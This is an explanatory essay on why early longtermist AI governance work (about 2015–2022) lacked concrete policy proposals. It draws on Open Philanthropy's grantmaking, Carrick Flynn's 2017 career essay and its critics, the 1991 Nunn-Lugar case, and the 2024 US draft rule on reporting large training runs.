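# The shortage of concrete policy proposals in early AI governance careers

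## What is a concrete policy proposal, and why did early AI governance need one?

AI governance is the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns systems already on the market or close to it, such as self-driving cars. Between about 2015 and 2022, a much smaller group, numbering in the dozens, worked on how governments and companies should handle future AI powerful enough to change the world as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did. Funders and career advisers in this group urged able people to take jobs in government, think tanks and AI companies, but admitted that they had few policies for those people to promote there.

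A concrete policy proposal specifies who should act, what they should do, and under what authority. "Governments should discourage reckless AI development" specifies none of these, so an official who agreed with it would still have no specific measure to approve.

### The funder, the researchers and the career advisers

Most of the circle came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many were also longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On that view, a catastrophe that cut the future short would be far worse than its immediate toll, and even a speculative risk of one deserves attention decades ahead.

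The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In a December 2020 post, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Luke Muehlhauser explained what the organisation funded and why. It focused on transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition covers any kind of AI with that much impact. Muehlhauser gave the example of a few narrow systems, which could qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and control and an accidental large-scale nuclear war followed.

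In a footnote to the post, Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants it had made at least partly to support AI governance. The first dates from 2015 and 17 date from 2020, so the field was still young when Muehlhauser described it. The recipients included the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that hosted much of the long-range thinking. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, received a grant at Yale in 2017 and another at the Oxford institute in 2018, where he led the group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Among the recipients in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University advised on technology and national security, and the Wilson Center ran seminars on AI for congressional staff.

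80,000 Hours, also on the list, is a British charity that gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It published guides, podcast interviews and job listings for people who wanted to work on AI policy. Many of its readers were effective altruists at the start of their careers, choosing between options such as a doctorate and a junior post in a ministry. Its advisers often wrote about career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that let a person do more good later. The idea was unusually influential in AI policy because newcomers had little to push for yet but could still prepare.

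Muehlhauser acknowledged that relatively few people working on AI governance shared these concerns. He found this understandable because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons and might be impossible to act on until later.

### From a broad aim to a finished draft

Turning the wish for AI to go well into a proposal that a minister can adopt takes several distinct pieces of work. One example can illustrate all of them.

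1. **An aim.** AI developers should race one another less, so that nobody skips safety work in order to be first.
2. **An intermediate goal**, which is something to achieve now because it should raise the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI later. In this case: governments can see large training runs, the long computations in which a developer builds a model.
3. **An instrument.** Developers must report any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation.
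4. **A draft.** A text that names the agency in charge, its legal power, the threshold, the penalty for failing to report, and the cost.

AI strategy research covers the move from the first step to the second. It is the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI, and it takes place before anyone has chosen a particular policy. The later steps call more for lawyers, engineers and people who know how an agency works. Policy implementation follows the draft and is the work of getting a chosen policy adopted and carried out, in government, companies or advocacy groups.

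Drafting a policy still takes thought after the main idea is settled, as a real draft of this policy shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, published it in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. The bureau's legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about the industries on which national defence depends. In an executive order of October 2023, the president had told the department to use that power on AI developers.

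The threshold was a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. The bureau also needed a rule for counting them. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of the arithmetic inside a neural network, counts as two operations. If the bureau had left that open, a developer could have halved its total by counting the pair as one. A second threshold covered clusters of linked computers able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the first threshold.

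Companies above either threshold would have had to email the bureau every quarter about their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about topics such as the model's security and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that compliance would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is little work for firms of that size.

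The draft relied on the penalty already in the regulations it would have joined. Under those regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security can subpoena a company that ignores a request for information and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would do little to deter a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives.

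None of this became binding. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*), and President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the rule in January 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*, 2025). A finished draft doesn't guarantee a policy, but it is still much more useful than an aim because officials can revise it, copy it or return to it later.

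The same instrument can also be drafted quite differently. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, under the Commission's *Article 52*. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that those two states and Illinois now have on transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

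The American draft's stated purpose was also very different from the aim at the top of the list. The Defense Production Act exists to keep industry ready for war, and the bureau had to argue in those terms. It explained in the Federal Register that it wanted the reports partly to make AI models safe and reliable enough for military use, and partly to judge whether the government should stimulate their development. So a person who supported a reporting duty in the hope of calming a race might have helped to build the office that speeds it up. Whether that is likely is a question for the second step, and skill at the fourth step cannot answer it.

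The early field had plenty of aims. It also had some instruments, and Muehlhauser praised several papers from 2019 and 2020 that explored mechanisms by which AI developers or states might cooperate. It mainly lacked intermediate goals and finished policy drafts. Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because for many candidates Muehlhauser could not tell whether success would do good or harm. Finished drafts were even scarcer, partly because there is little sense in paying lawyers to write a statute for a goal that may turn out to be a mistake.

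### What a ready proposal made possible in 1991

Muehlhauser opened his post with a case where every step was in place. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing. It held more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of fissile material, and more than a million of its citizens worked at nuclear facilities, many of them in growing financial trouble. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had funded a task force on the danger. A Harvard team under the physicist Ashton Carter wrote its report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*.

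The historian Benjamin Soskis later gathered the participants' accounts to find out how much the foundations' money had mattered. According to *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Representative Les Aspin had proposed an amendment to pay for humanitarian aid to Moscow and help with dismantling weapons. The White House gave it little support, colleagues saw it as a handout to an old enemy, and the sponsors withdrew it in mid-November. Six days later, on 19 November, David Hamburg, the president of the Carnegie foundation, brought Carter together with Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. Carter briefed them on the report. After the meeting, he stayed behind with three of the senators' aides and began to draft a bill.

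Two days later, Carter repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators. Several who had opposed the earlier amendment changed their minds, and the Senate passed the new one by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt reversal of opinion they had known in the Senate. President Bush signed the bill in December, about two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative brochure (2012). By 2013, the Nunn-Lugar programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles, according to figures Muehlhauser cites.

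This was a policy window, a limited period in which a government is unusually ready to adopt new policy on a subject. It was narrow because Congress was days from its recess. Nunn, Lugar and their staff could use it because they already had the provisions of the failed amendment, many of which reappeared in the new bill, and Carter's analysis to justify them.

The foundations' share of the credit is less certain. The senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived, and Soskis thought that Nunn might have passed something like it without the report, though almost certainly not as fast. Soskis had also not established how many of the report's specific recommendations went into the law. Soviet officials helped persuade people too. In an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lugar described their request for money and technicians as a significant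 motive for the bill. The case is good evidence that well-placed people can move very quickly when they have a workable text, but weaker evidence that an outside report will supply it.

It is also a story about careers, and it unfolded slowly. Carnegie had started its programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, eight years before the briefing, and had spent much of that time funding scholars and introducing them to officials. Carter and William Perry, a Stanford colleague who attended the November meeting, later joined the Clinton administration. Perry became Secretary of Defense, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the programme they had helped create.

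In a footnote, Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser cautioned that he was using the act only as an example of technology governance greatly reducing a catastrophic risk. He was not suggesting that the risks from AI resembled those from loose nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority.

For someone choosing a career in AI policy, the most important difference was what people knew. Senators in 1991 argued over the programme's cost and how it would look to voters, but hardly anyone doubted that securing stray warheads was a good idea. Carter remembered having "the study but not yet the audience of people in power". People who took the advice to enter AI policy in the late 2010s were training to become that audience, but they did not yet have a comparable study to act on.

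## Why was AI policy work said to be on hold in 2017?

Carrick Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its programme on AI strategy. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that much of the work on concrete AI policy was "necessarily on hold" until researchers had a better idea of what to aim for. He therefore expected that most people who wanted to help, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly for some time.

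Flynn wrote as a private member of the movement, not on behalf of the institute. He thanked the dozen people who had commented on drafts, including Allan Dafoe and Luke Muehlhauser, but did not claim that they endorsed the piece. His endnotes record some of their disagreements.

The essay now carries the label "No longer endorsed", without explanation. Flynn warned in 2017 that his views might change, but the label doesn't show whether he later rejected the diagnosis, the advice or only some details. The essay is still good evidence of what a well-placed person believed at the time.

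### The work that had to come first

Flynn thought the main questions in AI strategy research were too vague and too tangled together for most researchers to answer. These questions included whether one power or several would control advanced AI, how arms races develop, and how openly scientists should publish their results. Someone first had to turn them into questions that others could study. Flynn called this disentanglement research, a "squishy" term that he said he had made up for the post. His model was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, whose writing on advanced AI had already given other researchers questions to work on.

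In an endnote, Flynn gave an example from Ben Garfinkel, who had read a draft. Advanced AI might arrive through steady, piecemeal improvement, as industrial technology did, or through a sudden jump to systems more capable than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought it more likely that its arrival would not look much like either. Several writers had described their own scenarios but struggled to explain them to one another because their concepts were so vague. Garfinkel wanted a good classification of the scenarios, so that people could say that a policy would help in two of them but not in a third.

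With a classification like that, the rest of Flynn's sequence could begin. Forecasters could study which scenario was most likely, and political scientists could study how governments would behave in each. Their answers would give the field a strategic direction, which should lead to concrete recommendations. Until then, implementers such as officials, lobbyists, political staff and company advisers would have little to do. Flynn compared them to the framers of a house, who can't start until the foundation is finished.

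The whole sequence therefore depended on disentanglement, which very few people could do. Flynn had tried it and failed, and had watched people he considered much smarter struggle. He could recognise good disentanglement once someone had finished it, but he didn't know how they did it, and the only sign of talent he trusted was past success. His best advice to a beginner was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". He believed that a single advance could create work for dozens or hundreds of people, but he had no reliable way to find the person who would make it.

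This frustrated some of his readers. One searched the websites of two research institutes for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Another proposed a short essay test, since Flynn had said that good work was easy to recognise. The term caught on anyway, without becoming much clearer. In 2019 a forum user was still asking *How would you define disentanglement research*, starting from Flynn's original wording, and the forum's topic page on *disentanglement research* repeats that definition.

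Some of the people who read Flynn's draft doubted that this work was so central. He understood the disagreement to be about how many well-defined questions remained unanswered, and how much the answers would contribute to sound recommendations. If the field already had plenty of answerable questions in 2017, it could have hired ordinary economists and lawyers to work on them and learned from the results. Flynn gave no count of these questions.

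Jade Leung, who also commented on the draft, pointed out that Flynn's definitions left a gap between strategy research and implementation. Somebody has to study which policy mechanisms, such as a reporting rule for large training runs, could carry out a strategy. Flynn's summary described both "concrete policy research" and implementation as on hold, but the two need not wait for the same thing. A lawyer could have compared several versions of a reporting rule in 2017 without deciding whether any government should adopt one. Some of that work would have been wasted, but strategists would also have learned from it which of their goals a government could achieve.

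### The case for waiting

To show how little the field knew, Flynn listed policy questions that he thought it could not yet answer:

- Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser?
- Should there be a national AI laboratory?
- Should governments spend more on AI research?
- How should they regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator?
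- Should there be strict liability for AI accidents, so that a company pays for the harm even if it was not careless?

These are ordinary policy questions, and most people interested in politics could give a quick opinion on several of them. Flynn distrusted such opinions because the usual rules of thumb seemed to fail in this area. Thoughtful people had given him at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, competition law and government regulation of AI might do harm, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might do good. He found these ideas very counter-intuitive and stressed that nobody held them firmly, but they left him unsure even whether to push for more or less of each. Open Philanthropy later gave the same difficulty as a reason for having no list of goals.

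Uncertainty alone does not justify waiting, since governments often try the option that looks best and correct it later. Flynn argued that early choices in AI policy would be hard to correct. People who have just lobbied for a law would struggle to get its exact opposite passed, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. If advocates persuaded a government to found a national AI laboratory and then concluded that it was feeding a race, they would have to ask the same politicians to close it, against the wishes of its staff.

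The argument is strong when applied to an arms race, because no single government can call one off. It is weaker for measures such as the reporting rule, since the American order behind it lasted only 15 months. Flynn separated a few safe recommendations from the rest but did not sort the rest by how hard they would be to undo. A temporary reporting duty would have been much less risky for a government to try than a new national laboratory.

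His exceptions were what he called robust recommendations, policies that look good under most plausible accounts of how AI will develop. He thought there were only three or perhaps four. The first three were that governments should fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. The fourth, which he held tentatively, was to fund joint research projects between governments. These would be based in relatively neutral countries, be open to any member and share a strong commitment to the common good.

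One of Flynn's reviewers thought even this short list was potentially controversial, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that any detailed proposal could be robust yet. He agreed that arms races were probably bad but thought nobody knew the best way to avoid one. A big new international project might make the subject more political and create new ways for information to leak. Governments could instead give money or access to hardware to existing developers that agreed to inspections, but Brundage saw drawbacks in that too.

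The commenter Lee Sharkey was interested in the joint projects but found hardly anything written about them. He thought Flynn's fourth recommendation was really a high-priority research subject, which is a fair criticism of an idea on a list of safe bets.

None of the first three recommendations is a concrete policy proposal. Funding safety research comes closest, but an official would still need a budget, an agency and a definition of safety research. The joint projects and inspection subsidies are more specific, and those are the ones whose robustness Brundage questioned. Flynn's recommendations seem to have been robust largely because they were vague. Nearly everyone can support avoiding an arms race, but people disagree about how to do it.

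Flynn described a wide consensus in the community against proposing concrete policy too early, and a blog post from the previous month supports him. In August 2017, Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether efforts to make AI safe should include public outreach, and he summarised the replies in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He found that the predominant view among people working on AI safety was that only research was useful for now, and that even outreach to elites should wait. The first reason they gave was that the policy asks had "yet to be worked out".

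The people who answered Freitas-Groff gave a different explanation from Flynn's. They said there was little to tell a government because nobody yet knew how to program a safe AI. Flynn described a strategic gap, which a technical breakthrough would not have closed. A government that knew how to build a safe system would still have to decide whether to build one itself, share the method with rivals or make companies use it.

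Freitas-Groff also heard that regulation might constrain ethical developers and leave the field to worse ones. Another reason given for waiting was that the problems lay almost entirely in the future, so working on them was like working on climate change in 1900. He became more sympathetic to waiting but was not fully persuaded. He thought some goals were already within reach, such as better coordination between the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons, even if an outright ban made no sense. The institutions needed for those rules might later be useful for more powerful systems.

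### Flynn's advice to people choosing careers

Flynn's advice to readers depended on what they could do before the strategy was clear. He said anyone with a record of disentanglement research should contact the institute at once, even if they did not want to work there or were reluctant to leave their current job. He also wanted people with particular expertise, including Mandarin speakers, specialists in Chinese politics or international relations, forecasters, quantitative social scientists, lawyers, and people with high-level experience in policy or defence.

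Operations staff were also scarce. The institute alone had four operations posts to fill within months, and Flynn warned that the field could not absorb new researchers without managers and administrators. He had started in operations himself, flying from the United States at four days' notice for a three-week contract as an office manager. But one reviewer cautioned against encouraging highly qualified people to take junior posts in the hope of moving straight into research, and Flynn thought this was probably right.

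He expected most readers to fit none of these descriptions. He advised them to build career capital and seek positions of influence, above all in the US federal government. He thought an important post was worth pursuing even if the chance of getting it was low. Graduate school, internships, think tanks, party politics and advisory jobs at technology companies could all be useful preparation. He also urged people to attend the movement's meetings and follow its forums, so that the community would become a career network that could act together.

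The preparation was meant to allow a sudden mobilisation. If the strategic questions took a long time to answer and AI advanced quickly, many people might have to act at once within a narrow period. Anyone who began a career in government then would be too late. Flynn was asking people to spend years preparing to promote policies that nobody could yet describe. This is a reasonable bet only if someone eventually develops the policies and those people are still in a position to use them. Later career guides developed the same advice in much more detail.

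### Objections from readers

The fullest objection came from a commenter called klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of policymaking. klevanoff agreed with most of the essay, including the point that early choices are hard to reverse, but saw this as a reason not to wait, because early policies made by people who care less about safety would also last. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before. Officials in Washington had paid little attention when a computer beat a champion at the board game Go, but they noticed when President Putin spoke of AI's strategic importance. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was hiring for a new AI programme. klevanoff argued that governments would make policy even if Flynn's circle stayed silent, and that the policy would only be less considered as a result.

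This is a serious problem for Flynn because it uses his own premise. His case for waiting assumed that the choices would still be open when the research was done. klevanoff was right that governments would take up AI, but they were slow to address the systems that worried Flynn most. The American draft on reporting large training runs came seven years later, in 2024. There may therefore have been time for a few years of research before making proposals. Waiting until the whole strategy was clear was much riskier, since nobody could say how long that would take.

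klevanoff also argued that delay has direct costs, and gave the example of people who died before governments adopted sanitary standards. The comparison is not very good. People were already dying of bad sanitation, whereas most of the harm that Flynn feared lay in the future. The point about influence is stronger. Those who make recommendations early gain contacts and a reputation, and officials are more likely to consult them again. By the time a cautious group has settled its views, it may have lost its place in the discussion.

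Another of klevanoff's arguments was that the first people to explain AI to policymakers can shape how they think about it, so it would be better for officials to hear about it first as a safety issue than as a source of military advantage. This is plausible, but it is a better reason to talk to officials than to give them draft laws. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because a bad first explanation would be just as hard to correct. Flynn could have accepted the argument and still refused to recommend a policy on liability.

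A published proposal also gives other people something to improve, as klevanoff pointed out. Critics can find its weaknesses, and supporters can revise it long before a legislature considers it. The failed amendment that preceded the Nunn-Lugar bill is a good example, although hardly anyone disputed its goal. In AI policy, a well-made proposal could have attracted supporters to a goal that later proved harmful.

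klevanoff's remaining argument was that reversible mistakes are worth making early, while they are cheap, because people learn from them. The difficulty is to know which mistakes are reversible, and klevanoff suggested research on that question. A policy must also last long enough to teach something. The American reporting rule never took effect, so nobody found out whether companies would have complied or whether the answers would have been useful. It was easy to abandon, but for the same reason it produced no experience of how the rule worked in practice.

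David Krueger, an AI researcher who posted as capybaralet and later taught at Cambridge, questioned whether the bottleneck would ever clear. He wrote that trying to foresee every pitfall of a policy is a bit like trying to foresee every pitfall in an AI system's design. But he thought policymakers probably have a better chance than AI designers of correcting their mistakes, so it might be wiser to start with something and improve it through feedback. He also warned that some useful interventions might be possible only within the next one to five years. He suggested building connections between researchers in different countries, especially those working on ethics and safety.

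The case for starting early is strongest for policies that produce information. If developers had to report large training runs, a government would know who was building the most powerful systems, which strategists need to know in any scenario. Strategists who won't recommend such a requirement until the strategic picture is clear go without evidence that would help them understand it. The same reasoning supports a national laboratory much less, because a laboratory would change the race while people were still trying to understand it.

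Gruetzemacher (2018) soon took up the doubt about whether the questions had final answers. *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* draws on the literature on "wicked problems", which are social policy problems that traditional methods fail to solve. "Super wicked" problems, such as climate change, are even more complex. The paper classifies every type of AI strategy and policy problem as either wicked or super wicked. If this is right, research can still improve policy choices, but Flynn's implementers should not expect it to settle the questions before they start work.

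Another commenter thought people could do useful work on the AI policy governments were already making. Politicians were preparing for job losses from existing kinds of AI and gave little thought to more general systems, which they assumed were at least 20 years away. People worried about those general systems could work on employment policy, build a reputation, and stay in touch with the researchers until a clearer direction emerged. This would give new officials something to do, although a reputation in employment policy might not help them work on controlling dangerous technology.

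Ryan Carey, the founder of the forum, doubted that clever outsiders could do the disentangling at all. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and universities, complicated organisations that people may understand better through experience than through theory. Carey had some experience of the medical establishment, and he expected that ten smart effective altruists theorising about it would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. He had no evidence from AI policy itself. Flynn had also asked for people with high-level government experience, so the two disagreed less than it might seem.

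The difference matters most for newly hired officials. On Flynn's account, they build influence and wait for researchers to give them a direction. On Carey's, they can already do part of the research by learning how their ministry makes decisions, what legal powers it has and which requests it would ignore.

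## Why could the field's main funder not list goals worth pursuing?

Flynn wrote only for himself, but Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this work, had been just as cautious since 2015. At first its staff said they mainly feared that governments would regulate AI too early. By 2020 they said they doubted that they could tell helpful policies from harmful ones, and waiting would not necessarily solve that problem.

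### Early fears of premature regulation

Open Philanthropy began with what it called a shallow investigation, a brief look at a subject to decide how much more research it deserved. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its staff called both the risks and the policy options "poorly understood" and thought that advocating regulation "would be premature". They also considered whether funding the field might provoke bad regulation. They guessed that funding would instead make unwarranted rules less likely, because it would support careful study and governments might eventually regulate AI anyway.

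The investigation also described how the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit distributing $10 million from Elon Musk, planned to find good policies. It had invited proposals for research centres that would map the possible AI policies, choose criteria for judging them (such as whether anyone could verify compliance) and work out which policies best met them. The institute expected this last task to take most of the effort, because it required detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each policy. Five years later, Open Philanthropy still had no such ranking of policies.

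Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's founders, made AI a major priority in 2016. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. But in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016), he expected that regulation at that time would "probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". It might slow down systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that anyone he paid to discuss the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw attention to the subject, which might lead to such regulation.

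Karnofsky still wanted more policy research. He hoped that institutions with policy expertise would consider different scenarios for transformative AI, work out how governments and companies should react in each, and look for early signs of which one was coming. He was willing to fund public analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if it simply argued against intervention for the foreseeable future. But he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend without much work.

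A year later the organisation's programme officer for AI, Daniel Dewey, described the same difficulty in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He wanted to build two fields. Technical research on making AI systems reliable could draw on university departments full of people with the right skills, but research on what governments and companies should do had no obvious department to draw on, because it needed people who each understood geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology. Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field" and that its grants there were scattered and experimental.

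Dewey also explained why the funder was trying to build fields. Nobody can test several interventions on the long-term course of civilisation and keep the best one, but a funder can track whether a field is growing and improving. This is a sensible substitute, though Dewey acknowledged that it is imperfect. A field can gain many capable members who still disagree about what governments should do.

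The spending reflected the difference between the two fields. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the year's AI grants at about $40 million. OpenAI, then a non-profit AI developer, received $30 million of that, and three technical safety projects received $6.5 million. That left roughly $3.5 million for everything else, including policy. Muehlhauser later guessed that between 35% and 90% of the OpenAI grant had effectively supported AI governance. If he was right, the largest governance grant of 2017 went to an AI developer, and at least $10.5 million of it supported governance.

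### Goals that might do harm

By December 2020, Muehlhauser was describing a broader problem than premature regulation. He was unsure whether achieving an intermediate goal would have a positive or negative effect, and he called this sign uncertainty. It differs from doubt about whether a goal is achievable. A campaign to cure a disease may well fail, but few people worry that the cure would leave patients worse off.

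One of his examples was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. This might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by favouring development in states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach to technology. The effect depends on how much the rules would slow Western developers, how close their rivals are, and whether those rivals would adopt similar rules.

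His other example was faster AI development in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, and so make cooperation easier. But faster AI development would also leave less time to develop and test the technical and political solutions that transformative AI might require. In 2016 Karnofsky had considered slower development a downside of regulation, at least for the AI systems of the time. Muehlhauser treated the value of speed as an open question. His uncertainty weakened one of the organisation's earlier reasons for opposing regulation, but did not give it a reason to support any.

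Both examples are very broad. "Tighter regulation" covers thousands of possible laws with potentially very different effects. A licensing system that stopped most Western companies from training large models might well let others take the lead. A duty to report large training runs would be very unlikely to, since companies could keep training as before. Some of the uncertainty therefore came from asking about whole categories of policy, and drafting more specific proposals might have reduced it, though not eliminated it.

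### The cost of a possible harm

Muehlhauser illustrated the effect on grantmaking with a simple calculation. He imagined two grants of $1 million, each with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. The first grant does nothing if it fails. The second has a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Their expected values are:

- **Harmless failure:** (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, at $25,000 a unit.
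- **Possible harm:** (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 a unit.

The two grants are equally likely to succeed. They differ only in that a third of the second grant's failures do damage, which doubles its cost per unit of benefit.

The second grant is still better than nothing, so a goal can be good on balance despite sign uncertainty. The uncertainty mattered to Open Philanthropy because the organisation had other uses for its money and wanted each grant to meet a threshold of expected benefit per dollar. Muehlhauser had encountered the problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers want. A policy grant could therefore look worthwhile and still have a lower expected benefit per dollar than a technical one.

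A grant's expected value also depends on how bad the harm would be. If the second grant's worst outcome did 300 units of harm instead of 100, its expected value would fall to −20, and a funder should refuse it even though success was twice as likely as harm. Longtermists have to take such cases seriously because the harms that concern them most could be permanent.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the organisation spent so much on research. If a study could reveal beforehand whether the second grant would do harm, the funder could withhold the money in that case. The expected value would then rise from 20 units to 40, so the study would add as much value as the original grant. This assumes that somebody can carry out such a study, which Muehlhauser had reason to doubt by 2021.

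Muehlhauser said in a footnote that there was no concrete list of goals because his team's expectations about how each goal would affect transformative AI were still changing a great deal as they learned more.

The organisation did have a few goals. It supported work on ways to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems, meaning strong reasons to believe they will behave as intended. It also wanted more people to understand how difficult this is. Like Flynn's robust recommendations, these goals are hard to object to but too vague for a legislator to vote on.

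### What Open Philanthropy funded instead

Without a list, the money went mainly to activities that might be useful whichever goals turned out to be right. Muehlhauser described four:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals the organisation already accepted
- field-building, such as scholarships and career advice
- training and advice for governments and companies

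He guessed that 22 of the 37 grants on his list went almost entirely to AI governance, and 14 of those 22 dated from 2020.

GovAI was his example of both research and field-building, and its funding started small. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts totalling $299,320 to Yale for Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI. The gifts paid for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's costs while he worked in Oxford. Oxford University received a further £323,646 (about $430,000) for the same research, according to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner.

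Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* records a $450,000 grant to GovAI in May 2020. Open Philanthropy explained that GovAI planned to use the money for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. In December 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,537,600 over two years for research and for a "talent pipeline" of people who wanted to enter the field. These four commitments come to about $3.7 million.

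The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was a far bigger investment. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* sets out the case for the January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years that launched the think tank. Open Philanthropy's staff expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept advancing quickly. They could not foresee which details would matter, so they wanted well-informed advisers in place before decisions had to be made. Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research agency, would lead the centre.

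The staff also hoped to correct what they saw as a mistake among national security officials in Washington, who often equated technological superiority with safety. A lead over rivals does not prevent accidents or arms races. CSET would follow developments in other countries, write briefings with practical policy options, and train people for important posts.

Open Philanthropy acknowledges on the same page that the grant might do harm. CSET might be too early to give useful advice, and it might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it trusted Matheny's team to be careful and was willing to make risky bets with large possible benefits. So it could fund ambitious policy work without being sure the work would do more good than harm, at least when it thought highly of the people and did not have to choose a particular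 policy for them to promote.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy increased its support for CSET, adding $8 million in January 2021 and another $38.92 million over three years that August. CSET's three grants total almost $102 million, about 27 times the combined value of the four commitments to GovAI and Dafoe's earlier research. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to spend heavily on policy advice well before it had decided what the advice should be.

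### Three bottlenecks in 2021

In July 2021, Muehlhauser gave a franker account in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written for readers who already knew about effective altruism and longtermism. It presents his own views, not Open Philanthropy's. He reported that the organisation had struggled since about 2015 to find enough governance grants that met its standards, and he blamed three bottlenecks.

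Very few people shared the longtermist outlook, and even fewer also had the skills to work on AI governance. Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist. He based this on an estimate of 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% of respondents ranked the long-term future as their top cause, which gives 2,600. For comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Most of the governance grants had therefore supported people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists and might never have heard of the idea.

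That need not have been a serious obstacle, since a foundation can hire a lawyer to draft a reporting rule without asking what the lawyer thinks about the distant future. But the foundation has to know that it wants the rule. The bottleneck was deciding which goals to pursue, a problem Muehlhauser called a lack of strategic clarity. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm. A 2022 survey later put similar questions to a wider group of specialists.

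The veterans also disagreed about more basic matters, such as whether faster or slower progress would make an AI catastrophe less likely, whether developers could use methods like those of the day to reliably align a system far more capable than people, and how a catastrophe would most probably happen. Muehlhauser suspected there might be even less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because the field had more veterans and so more opinions. This complicates Dewey's plan to measure progress by the field's growth, since that growth may have reduced agreement.

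Muehlhauser thought Open Philanthropy could be clear enough in its own views to commit large sums even while others disagreed. But he took the disagreement as evidence that the questions were hard to resolve. He had also found agreement on strategy harder to reach in AI governance than in longtermist work on pandemics, another of the organisation's areas, so the need to think far ahead cannot fully explain the disagreement.

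The funder could pay researchers to answer the questions, but the remaining bottleneck was defining projects that outsiders could carry out and that would still show which goals were worth pursuing. Sometimes the research might reveal dangerous information. More often, Muehlhauser thought, people approach a question differently when they are not considering it from a longtermist perspective. An economist studying tighter AI regulation, for instance, might measure its effects on prices and innovation well but never consider whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

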